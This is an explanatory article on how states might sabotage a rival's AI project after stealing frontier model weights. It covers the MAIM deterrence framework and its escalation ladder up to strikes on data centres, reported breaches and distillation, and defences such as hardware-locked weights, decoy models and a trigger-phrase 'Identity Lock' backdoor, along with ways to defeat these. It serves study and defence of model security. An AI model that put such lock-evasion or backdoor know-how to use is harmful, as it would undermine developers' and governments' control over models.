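# Sabotaging a rival's AI project after model weights are stolen

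## What does a thief gain from stolen weights, and what could sabotage be for?

Sabotage of an AI project is deliberate action by one state to degrade, delay or disable another state's ability to build or run advanced AI models. It is one possible response when a foreign state steals a model's weights, the most valuable file an AI company owns. Methods range from cyber operations against the thief's computers to physical attacks on its data centres. The best-known proposal for such sabotage, the 2025 framework of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), was designed to counter bids for AI dominance and would need some adaptation to cover theft.

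The stolen file holds the model's weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up most of a model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. RAND (2024), a US research institute, describes weights as the learnable parameters that come out of training on massive data sets. In training, computers feed the model examples, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the numbers slightly to bring the next attempt closer. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the numbers. The computer uses them to calculate an answer to a user's request. Both training and inference need compute, meaning chips and the calculations they perform. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, but the developer does this only once per model. Inference takes little compute per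 answer, but the total grows with every answer.

Stealing weights means copying them, because they are data. The developer still has the original and can keep selling and improving it, but it no longer has exclusive use of the model. Someone else can now run and alter the same model, and returning a stolen disk would not undo that, because the thief could still have other copies.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, requires no break-in but produces only an imitation.

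### What the copy gives and what it lacks

A thief can use a stolen model's capabilities as soon as it has chips to run the model on. Developing a frontier model takes vast computing facilities, specialist staff and billions of dollars, and HuffPost Greece's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* noted that a thief would get much of that value without spending a comparable amount. The same article points to the missing safeguards. A commercial developer refuses some requests, watches for misuse and closes accounts, but it can't do this for a copy on the thief's own machines. For an intelligence service, this may matter more than the money, since it could use the model for hacking or weapons research without an American company monitoring its requests.

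A thief can also train the copy further on its own data and train away its refusals. It can distil from the copy without the limits outsiders face. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Anthropic bans the accounts of suspected distillers, blocks their network addresses, and makes its models summarise their reasoning so that outsiders have less to train on. Unlimited distillation is valuable because finding or creating effective training data has become a major part of frontier work, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April.

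Help with AI research is the hardest gain to estimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that AI systems were beginning to accelerate their own development. If a stolen model can write code and run experiments, it speeds up the thief's later AI work. But experiments also use compute, so a thief with few chips would have to choose between running the model and running the experiments it proposes.

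Stealing an advanced model's weights would roughly erase the American lead in that one model on the day of the theft, but not the lead as a whole. The weights come without the chips, the training data, the training code, and the staff who remember which approaches failed and why. They also come without the next model, which the developer is probably already training. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, therefore overstated the effect when he warned AI companies in the autumn of 2026 that China could wipe out the American lead in a single click by stealing advanced weights (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters).

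The case of Linwei Ding illustrates how much valuable knowledge lies outside the weights. Ding, a former Google engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents while he was setting up AI ventures in China. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) lists the contents: designs for Google's own AI chips, and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. These secrets applied to making and running models in general, so they would have stayed useful longer than any single set of weights.

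Some thieves have more know-how than others. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that Chinese laboratories do serious engineering research. He credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 mainly to a change in how the company trained it, and only secondarily to anything copied. A laboratory like that could build on stolen weights far better than a country with no AI industry. It would also need them less, because its own models are already close behind.

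### How a copy ages

The stolen model improves only if the thief improves it, while the developer goes on to build better ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the best model a year after the theft could handle tasks eight times as long as the stolen one can. The trend is less certain for the newest models because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

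Open models also reduce the value of a stolen copy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and a decent free one. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 58. The leading score earlier that month had been 53. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported a comparison in which Xiaomi's newest open model scored about 46 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, scored 44. Open models were therefore about a dozen points behind the leader. That gap is substantial but unlikely to be permanent, since the top score can rise five points in a month.

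If everyone keeps moving at the same pace, the thief's head start roughly equals its lag behind the frontier minus the stolen model's age at the time of the theft. Suppose the thief's own models trail the frontier by nine months, and it steals a model that is two months old. Its own work will match the stolen model in seven months. A thief that trails by only three months gets a one-month head start from the same theft. The advantage could last longer if the thief steals a model that the developer has not yet released, or if the copy speeds up the thief's own research.

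All of this concerns relative value, which is what counts in a race. In absolute terms, the copy can do next year whatever it could do when the thief took it. An example from early December 2026 shows why that matters. US officials had revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break certain encryption standards, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), and the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. The officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. If a stolen model had such an ability, the arrival of better models elsewhere would not make it less dangerous. The ability would lose its value as the victims changed their encryption, but the messages the thief had already collected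 would stay exposed.

### What is on record

As of early December 2026, no government or AI developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. Alper, reporting on Khanna's letters, noted that few cases of weight theft by malicious actors of any kind are known. The lack of public reports is weak evidence that such thefts haven't happened, because a victim may not know its weights were copied or may prefer not to announce it. Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask what attempts they knew of.

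Several break-ins took place in 2026, but no published account describes anyone reaching frontier weights. In July, three researchers from a firm named Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository in under 72 hours, using less than $3,000 of AI services, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). In October, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's systems in less than 12 hours through flaws in third-party business software and reached salary data, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic said that they had not reached source code or weights, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Both companies have an interest in how the breach is described, since Cathedral sells cyber security and Anthropic's business depends on trust. The same month,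 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

In the incident that came closest to models, criminals twice breached Fireworks AI, a smaller company that provides AI infrastructure to other firms, in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions stolen datasets and other AI-related data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, adds that the attackers reached partially created AI models. Those were not frontier weights, and nobody has publicly blamed a state.

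Ding's case did involve an alleged state beneficiary, and it shows how hard that link is to prove. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge dismissed the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The theft convictions stood. A government considering sabotage would rely on intelligence and would not have to persuade a criminal court, but it would still have to infer a link between the thief and a state.

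Distillation is much better documented. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China rejects such claims. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Fedasiuk would call that an overstatement, since he expects an end to distillation to slow Chinese laboratories but not stop them. American officials often call distillation "theft", so headlines about stolen AI usually concern model outputs, not weights. Google made the distinction in February, when it said that the extraction attempts it had seen came through legitimate access routes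 and involved no intrusion into its networks, according to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026).

State theft of weights is worth taking seriously because a capable state could probably steal frontier weights if it tried hard enough. RAND's 2024 study set out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last. For one method of attack, exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, RAND gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of success and the best-resourced states more than 80 percent. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not sufficient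 against government-backed hackers who use advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal. Whether any state has stolen frontier weights is not publicly known.

### What sabotage could be for

Suppose that a theft has happened and the victim's government is considering sabotage. It could be after four different things.

The narrowest aim of sabotage is to disable the stolen copy, so that the thief can no longer run it or no longer trusts its output. The benefit is limited by how useful the copy still is to the thief. If an operation takes six months to prepare, it may destroy a copy the thief was about to replace.

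A government could instead try to slow the AI project that uses the copy, by degrading its chips, power supply, data or software. This can work even if every copy survives, and success is measured in months of delay. It also harms work that is unrelated to the stolen model but runs on the same machines.

A third aim of sabotage is to punish the thief, which an attack can do without much effect on its AI capability. Sanctions, indictments and expulsions can also punish the thief, and most of them are less dangerous.

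Finally, the government may want to deter further thefts, by this thief or by others who are watching. To be deterred, they must understand what happened and why. A state that blames its data centre's failure on bad luck will not learn that stealing weights has consequences. This aim conflicts with disabling a copy or slowing a project, because the effects of those operations often last longest when the target does not notice the sabotage.

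Strategists divide the ways of influencing an opponent similarly. Deterrence by denial means convincing someone that an act will fail, as when a heavy lock puts off a bicycle thief. If states expected every stolen copy to become useless within weeks, they would have little reason to steal one. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act easy but threatens a penalty, such as a fine for riding the bus without a ticket. Compellence is pressure to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing, as when an electricity company cuts off a customer until they pay an overdue bill.

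Deterrence cannot prevent a theft that has already succeeded, but the victim can still try to disable the copy or compel the thief to delete it. The electricity company can see when the money arrives, whereas a government that demanded deletion would have no comparable way to tell that the last copy was gone, and so no obvious point at which to stop applying pressure.

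## What does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction claim, and where does theft fit?

The most developed theory of sabotage between AI powers is about deterrence, and it concerns a rival's ambitions more than its thefts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) sets it out. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They predict that if one state makes an aggressive bid to build it first and dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the attempt, and that states which foresee this will be reluctant to try. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack.

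### Why rivals would intervene

The argument considers a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of what it builds, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other country could resist it, even one with nuclear weapons. If the rival loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the state that built it. The threatened state has a reason to intervene in both cases, so it doesn't have to settle the dispute over whether anyone could control such a system.

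Critics point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which seems too small a gap for either to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead could grow very quickly. They expect AI systems to eventually take over AI research completely, a process they call an intelligence recursion. The first state to start one could run an enormous number of AI systems as researchers, each helping to design better successors, and turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. A promise to use the result peacefully would not reassure other states, because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

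Rivals also have the means to sabotage a project. Frontier training takes place in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja judge security at most laboratories to be lax. The best chips come through a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it needs for the race.

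A government that bids for dominance should therefore expect rivals to disable its project before it is finished. This is mainly deterrence by denial, in which leaders hold back because they don't want to spend billions on a machine that will never work. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen without a treaty, as long as states understand their situation. The result would be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents this as the main attraction of MAIM, since mutual deterrence slows both rivals down instead of speeding them up as a race would.

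According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the stalemate would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could also disrupt it. A country that lacks either ability can't take part in a mutual standoff.

### The escalation ladder

A state that wants to stop an AI project can start with something less severe than a missile strike. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the options on an escalation ladder, a list of hostile steps ordered from mildest to most severe.

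The lowest rung is espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building, how far it has got and where the work takes place. This does no damage, but every later step depends on it, because a state can't target an attack without knowing which data centre is training the model it fears.

Covert sabotage comes next. Insiders or hackers damage the model, its training data or the production of its chips, so the finished model performs worse than its developers hoped. Training runs often disappoint for ordinary reasons, so the developers may never learn that anyone interfered.

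An overt cyberattack stops work by disabling, for example, a data centre's cooling or power supply. The attacker doesn't disguise the sabotage, so the developers know that someone caused the failure, though they may not know who.

If cyberattacks fail, leaders may consider a kinetic attack, which means physically destroying the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a last resort and think it would probably be unnecessary. They describe a further escalation to broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks non-AI assets that its rival values.

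Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) is more explicit about the higher steps of escalation. Its list includes killing top researchers and ends with nuclear weapons. Delaney considers each step much less likely than the one before it.

Starting with a limited attack gives both sides time to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja see an early, limited attack as a way to tell a rival that it has crossed a line when diplomacy has failed to get that across. They also argue that the general risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can identify the saboteur. This is plausible for a government that knows such attacks happen, but less so for one that has never noticed any.

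The safety of the standoff depends on states being able to threaten a rival's AI project by means less drastic than missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* considers a future in which better surveillance and security protect AI projects from hackers and insiders, leaving ballistic missiles as the only threat. A standoff that depended on them would be dangerously unstable.

### Keeping the standoff stable

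Hendrycks and colleagues believe the standoff would arise by itself but governments would have to maintain it. They want states to tell each other which activities would provoke an attack and what kind of attack to expect. If both sides know this in advance, a government whose data centre is disabled is less likely to mistake the attack for the start of a war. The clearest red line they offer is an intelligence recursion, though critics doubt that anyone could tell exactly when one had begun. They also want states to get better at cyberattacks, so that no leader has to choose between missiles and doing nothing.

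"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends building large AI data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. This follows the Cold War example of the superpowers, which placed many missile silos far from cities. Delaney would also keep data centres apart from important military and civilian facilities. Attacking a data centre is much more dangerous if it shares a power station with a city or does computing for the armed forces.

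Inspections would help states identify threatening data centres. The same kind of chips can be used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions, and an outsider who can't tell how a data centre is using them may attack the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states enough leverage to demand access. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections, but doubt that governments would adopt either quickly without pressure.

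Finally, states should agree not to fortify their data centres. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, because a country that could stop the other's missiles might feel free to strike first. A giant data centre deep underground could cause similar alarm. But following this advice could make theft easier, since some of the weaknesses that expose a project to sabotage also expose its weights to thieves.

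### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a companion article published in Time the same week as the paper, notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted roughly four years before the Soviet Union caught up and a tense balance followed. It predicts a similar course for AI. Both kinds of standoff depend on fear and last only while each side remains vulnerable.

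Under MAD, retaliation comes after an attack, and the prospect of it prevents the attack. A maiming attack, however, has to come before the rival has done what everyone fears, because afterwards it may be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and call MAIM preemption, comparing it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists usually use "preemption" to mean striking an enemy who is about to attack. They call an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later "preventive", and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves wrote of "preventive sabotage" in 2025.

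A preventive attack also has less room for failure than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear power can lose most of its missiles and still deter an attack, because the few that survive could destroy several cities. A state that relies on sabotage has to find the dangerous project and stop it in time, and if it misses one, it may not get another chance.

A dangerous AI project is harder to detect than a missile launch, which satellites can see, because no instrument registers when a project becomes dangerous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably, and that the people who proposed MAIM underestimate this difficulty.

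Hendrycks and Khoja say they used the parallel with nuclear deterrence mainly to explain MAIM, and that the case for it rests on the features of AI. Other objections miss their target because they rely on that parallel. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, treats it as part of the proposal. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Delaney fault MAIM because retaliation would be less reliable than under MAD and the victim might not know who had attacked. But sabotage that disables a project works whether or not the victim knows who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja also say MAIM would need to last only some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify, whereas MAD has held for most of a century.

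In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Andreas Kluth prefers a different Cold War idea for the AI race, the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The strategist Thomas Schelling used it for opponents who can't credibly threaten to destroy each other, because they would die too, but who can each raise the risk of an accident. Kluth is writing about the race in general, though his comparison also suits the ladder, where a government chooses its own next step but not its rival's response.

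### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that states will deter each other from bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, and that governments should encourage this standoff and make it more stable. Delaney complains that replies to the paper have often confused the first claim, which is descriptive, with the second, which is normative. Someone can accept one without the other, either because they expect the attacks but dread them, or because they welcome the standoff but doubt that any government would make the effort.

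The authors deny advocating attacks. But they wrote in Time that the United States "must make clear" that a destabilising rival project will provoke retaliation, and that it should expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of rival programmes. Urging a government to threaten an attack is different from urging it to attack, but a government that has prepared an attack and announced what would trigger it is much closer to carrying it out.

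Delaney estimates how likely the descriptive claim is to come true by splitting it into three steps. In his example, the United States leads and China sabotages it, though he thinks the logic fits any pair of rivals. First, China would have to expect that an American monopoly on superintelligence would topple its government or end its status as a great power, which he considers about 70 percent likely. Second, it would have to carry out attacks that delay the American project by at least six months, which he puts at about 60 percent. Third, the United States would have to give way instead of fighting on, which he also puts at about 60 percent. Multiplying the three gives a probability of about 25 percent.

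Delaney says he can multiply the probabilities because the steps are more or less independent. This is puzzling, because he worded the later steps as conditional. He asks how likely China is to attack *if* it feels threatened, and how likely Washington is to give way *if* China has attacked. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct however closely the steps are connected. Independence matters only if each 60 percent is an estimate for that step taken alone, in which case, without independence, the overall probability could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

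The steps seem connected. Delaney himself remarks that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response. Suppose that China feels threatened and there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would give way. Suppose also that China predicts the American response fairly well, attacking with a probability of 80 percent if the United States would give way and 30 percent if it wouldn't. The chance of an attack is still 60 percent (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3), but now most attacks happen when they would succeed. The overall probability rises to 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34 percent.

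The connection could also lower the estimate. Washington may be least willing to give way when it expects to gain the most, which is also when China would be most afraid. If there is a 50 percent chance that China attacks in cases where Washington would give way, and a 75 percent chance in cases where it wouldn't, the chance of an attack is again 60 percent, but the overall probability falls to 21 percent.

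The calculation also leaves out the best result for MAIM, in which Washington never starts the race because it expects sabotage. Deterrence would then have worked without any Chinese attack causing a delay. Delaney mentions this possibility, but his three figures don't cover it. His 25 percent is an informed guess at the chance of reaching MAIM through actual attacks, and the chance that threats alone would be enough is additional.

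Even if the prediction is sound, it does not settle the normative claim. Delaney compares a conflict over AI that turns into nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown between the two countries, and an uninterrupted American race to superintelligence. People will rank these differently, depending on how much they think extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe and how they feel about a future shaped partly by China. Someone who thinks safety is almost hopeless without a long pause might accept a risk of missile strikes to get one, unless they expect the strikes to lead to nuclear war.

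The idea of attacking data centres is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who believes superintelligence would kill everyone, called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough. We need to shut it all down*. If a country that had not agreed to the ban built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other states should be prepared to bomb it, even at some risk of nuclear war. Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* took its headline from that passage.

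Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted a ban that would bind every country, including the United States, and he wanted governments to stop treating AI as a conflict between national interests. MAIM depends on those interests. Each state acts to avoid being dominated, and it can keep building AI that other states don't find threatening. Yudkowsky would be concerned about a thief only if it owned a large computing cluster, and the source of its weights would not matter.

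### What changes when a rival steals weights

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a bid for dominance triggers sabotage, and weight theft alone is not such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues instead list "model weights stolen" among the covert actions on their escalation ladder, next to acts that damage a project. Theft damages nothing, but it ends the developer's exclusive hold on the model, which a bid for dominance requires. A state that fears a rival's dominance could therefore steal the rival's weights to prevent it, just as it might corrupt them.

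A victim of theft is likely to see sabotaging the thief's project as a fair response. The thief could reply that it had taken a mild step against a project that threatened its survival, and that the sabotage is an escalation. The strength of that excuse depends on whether the victim was making a bid for dominance, and the two governments are unlikely to agree about that. MAIM therefore supports sabotaging a thief only if the stolen copy helps the thief towards dominance, which depends on who the thief is.

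A laggard, meaning a state well behind the leader, can narrow the gap by stealing a recent model. Delaney gives this as a reason why such a state might never need to attack. If it can keep stealing the leader's models, no large gap opens up and it has no monopoly to fear. Theft would then provide the stability that MAIM expects from sabotage, without damaging the leader's project. Hendrycks and Khoja partly support this when they warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it came to believe it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. A leader who disabled the laggard's stolen copy might revive its fear of a monopoly.

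Theft may not create a stable balance, because stolen weights come without chips. If two states have the same model but one has five times the compute, that state can run about five times as many automated researchers. Delaney therefore doubts that equal models would make China an equal competitor. Even if the balance were stable, fear that the thief would use the copy for hacking or weapons research could be reason enough for the victim to disable it.

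A thief that is nearly level with the leader is more dangerous. A state three months behind might steal an unreleased model that the leader was about to use for automated AI research. The thief would then have the leader's best model as well as whatever its own laboratories do better, while the leader would have gained nothing. With comparable compute, the thief could begin an intelligence recursion at the same time as the leader, or sooner. That would be the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM concerns, and the victim would have reason to sabotage it. But the justification would be the recursion, and it would be just as strong if the thief had built the model itself.

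Theft changes how much warning the victim gets. A rival that develops its own models improves over months, which gives spies time to notice, but a thief's capability jumps on the day it starts running the copy, while its data centres look the same from outside. A victim that has discovered the theft can judge the danger well, because it can test the original model. One that hasn't may believe it still has a three-month lead. However, discovering the theft may also lead the victim to start its own recursion early, which would give the thief grounds for sabotage. Because the two would be so close in capability, each government could sincerely believe that the other was the one bidding for dominance.

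Deterrence is least useful if the weights reach a rogue actor such as a terrorist group, which has no large AI project to lose and may not care about retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this danger under nonproliferation, the effort to keep dangerous technology away from such actors. They worry about AI capable enough at hacking or virology to help people cause a catastrophe they could not cause alone. Their article in Time proposes controlling chips like uranium, with close records of where each chip goes and powers to shut down smuggling routes. Weights are harder to control because they are only a file.

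Theft by a state can lead to the same danger. Every laboratory or agency that receives the stolen copy could leak it, and the thief may guard it less carefully than the developer did. Neither government would want terrorists to have the model, so both have an interest in keeping the copy secure. Attacking the thief's data centres could make a leak more likely if the thief responded by storing copies in more places. Once a rogue group has the weights, threats and delays achieve little, and sabotage is useful mainly if it can stop the group from running the model.

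## Can a stolen copy be disabled?

To stop someone from running a stolen model, a saboteur has to destroy or disable every copy of the weights, and a careful thief will have duplicated them at once. One copy can run in a data centre while others are stored on disconnected drives in other cities. Hackers can't reach those drives while they are offline, and the saboteur would have to find them before a missile could destroy them.

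Destroying half of the copies of the stolen weights achieves very little, because the thief can replace them from any copy that remains. An AI project is easier to damage because it depends on chips, power and staff, which nobody can duplicate overnight. If an attacker destroys half of the project's chips, it loses roughly half of its compute.

Suppose the thief keeps five copies and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all five is about 59 percent (0.9^5), and with ten copies it falls to about 35 percent. The real chance is probably much lower, because it can't exceed the chance of destroying the best-hidden copy, which may be close to zero.

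The attacker also can't tell when it has finished, because a copy on a drive in a safe uses no power and sends no messages. The developer can't disable a stolen copy remotely either. PromptRiskDB's *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks, notes that a developer can't withdraw a model once its weights have leaked.

### One server or a data centre

A thief can run one copy of a large model on a single server. If a model has 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte, the file is about 1,000 gigabytes (GB), small enough for one portable drive. To run the model at a useful speed, the thief has to load the weights into the chips' own memory. Manufacturers sell servers with eight AI chips that have 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total.

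That leaves 128 GB of working memory for the text of tasks in progress, so the server could handle only a limited number of long tasks at once. A thief could make room by storing each parameter less precisely, though this usually lowers quality somewhat. At half a byte per parameter, the weights shrink to 500 GB and fit on four chips.

The sizes of closed frontier models are not public, so the figure of a trillion is only an illustration. The conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because a model five times as large would need five of these servers, which would still fit in an ordinary room.

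Automated AI research requires much more hardware than running one copy. A thief who wanted to run 5,000 copies at once, each on its own eight-chip server, would need 40,000 chips. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, the servers would draw about 50 megawatts before cooling, enough for tens of thousands of homes. One server can work on several tasks at once, which lowers the total, but running the experiments the copies propose would require more chips. An installation of that size is hard to hide, and an attacker can damage it by cyber or physical means without finding any backups of the weights.

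Sabotage is least effective against uses that need few chips. An intelligence service could do a lot of its search for flaws in a rival's software on a few servers. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Such a state would probably keep the model for its own agencies, and the few servers they need could be in any government building.

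### Weights that run only on approved chips

A saboteur can't count on reaching every copy after a theft, so developers might do better to prepare the weights beforehand, for example by making them unusable on anyone else's machines. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to use them, and an intruder on that computer can copy them then. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists encrypted processing among the newer defences for weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes AI chips that would encrypt a model's weights during training so that only authorised chips could run the model. Governments would have to require such chips for large training runs.

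In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in which the weights never return to their normal form. A language model passes text through a stack of blocks, and each block calculates thousands of intermediate values. A few of these are unusually large and matter far more than the rest. Li and colleagues found the units that produce them in an early block, then rearranged the next weights so that they work only if the values arrive in a secret order. A small circuit added to the chip uses a key stored in the hardware to put the values in that order. On any other chip, the values reach the wrong weights and the model produces rubbish.

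An attacker might still recover most of the model's ability by guessing the positions of the few most important values. To prevent this, the researchers first blended the values so that all mattered about equally. They tested the lock on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Every model was unusable without the right key, and the lock added less than 0.1 percent to the computation at a moderate key length.

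The researchers also attacked their own lock by comparing the locked model's output with that of a working one and adjusting a guessed key to bring the two closer. The attack restored at most 86 percent of the protected positions when the lock covered 256 units, and at most 38 percent when it covered 8,192. But each attempt was limited to two hours on a workstation with one graphics card, while a state could run the attack for months on thousands of chips.

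Li and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough compute might use distillation to build a replacement for the whole locked block. They apply the lock to a finished model, so an unlocked original exists at some point, and a thief with deep access inside the company might steal that instead. A thief could also obtain some of the approved chips, but could then run only as many copies as those chips allowed.

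Locking weights to hardware would be expensive because the developer would need specially modified chips wherever it served customers, including in data centres it rents from other companies. A lost key or a failed locking circuit would also disrupt service for paying users.

Another kind of lock leaves the model usable but makes it harder to retrain. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed at Apple for developers who publish their weights. A computer running a model calculates forwards through its layers and can discard each intermediate result after using it. Training also requires a calculation backwards through the same layers, for which the computer must keep those results or calculate them again. The researchers replaced parts of a model with much deeper stacks of thin layers that gave nearly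 the same answers. This disproportionately increased the memory or computation needed for the backward calculation.

On a small version of Qwen3, an open model, retraining the locked weights to a given quality took at least 6.4 times as much computation as retraining the originals. Locking also made the model worse for ordinary users, lowering its score on a general knowledge test from 40.3 to 36.8 percent, though the researchers expect a developer with access to the original training data to lose less. In a larger version, the strongest lock more than doubled the time needed to read a short prompt and added about a fifth to the time for a very long one.

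This lock would hinder a thief who wanted to remove the model's refusals or train it for military work, but it would not stop the thief from using the copy on the first day. Even that protection assumes the attacker's budget is far below the cost of distilling a new model, and Sakamoto and colleagues accept that no lock can withstand a richer attacker. A state with a serious AI project has a larger budget than that, but the lock might still delay it by some months, during which the stolen model would fall further behind the frontier.

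Research on all kinds of locks is at an early stage. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of image and video models, finds that methods for locking a model are much less developed than methods for proving afterwards who owned it. Proof of ownership could help a government accuse a thief, but it does not disable the stolen copy.

### Decoys and hidden behaviours

A developer could also leave a decoy for the thief to take. The simplest would be an older, weaker model labelled as the newest one. Even a thief who eventually noticed would have wasted time and might have revealed the intrusion by copying the file.

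Deliberately flawed weights would be harder to get right. Li and colleagues cite research in which removing a quarter of the layers from the open model Llama 2 barely reduced its performance, so mild random damage might accomplish nothing. Damaging the few values that matter most would ruin the model, but the thief would notice in the first test. A useful flaw would have to fall between these extremes, letting the model pass ordinary tests but fail later at something important.

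If the developer sells access to the real model, a capable thief can check whether the stolen copy is a decoy by asking both the same questions and comparing the answers. A decoy is therefore more likely to succeed if it imitates a model that is not yet on sale. The thief could also look for the weights on the machines that serve customers, because the developer can't run decoys there without giving its customers a bad model. The people who work with the weights every day have to know which file is real, so a thief with help from an insider may know too.

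A third possibility is to train the real model to behave differently for a thief. *Identity Lock* (2025) describes a model that works only when a request contains a secret phrase. The researchers put the phrase at the start of most of the training examples, perhaps 90 percent. In the rest, they left it out and replaced the answers with refusals, so the model learned to say it didn't know whenever the phrase was missing. A thief might get around this by finding the phrase in the developer's own software or by training the refusals away.

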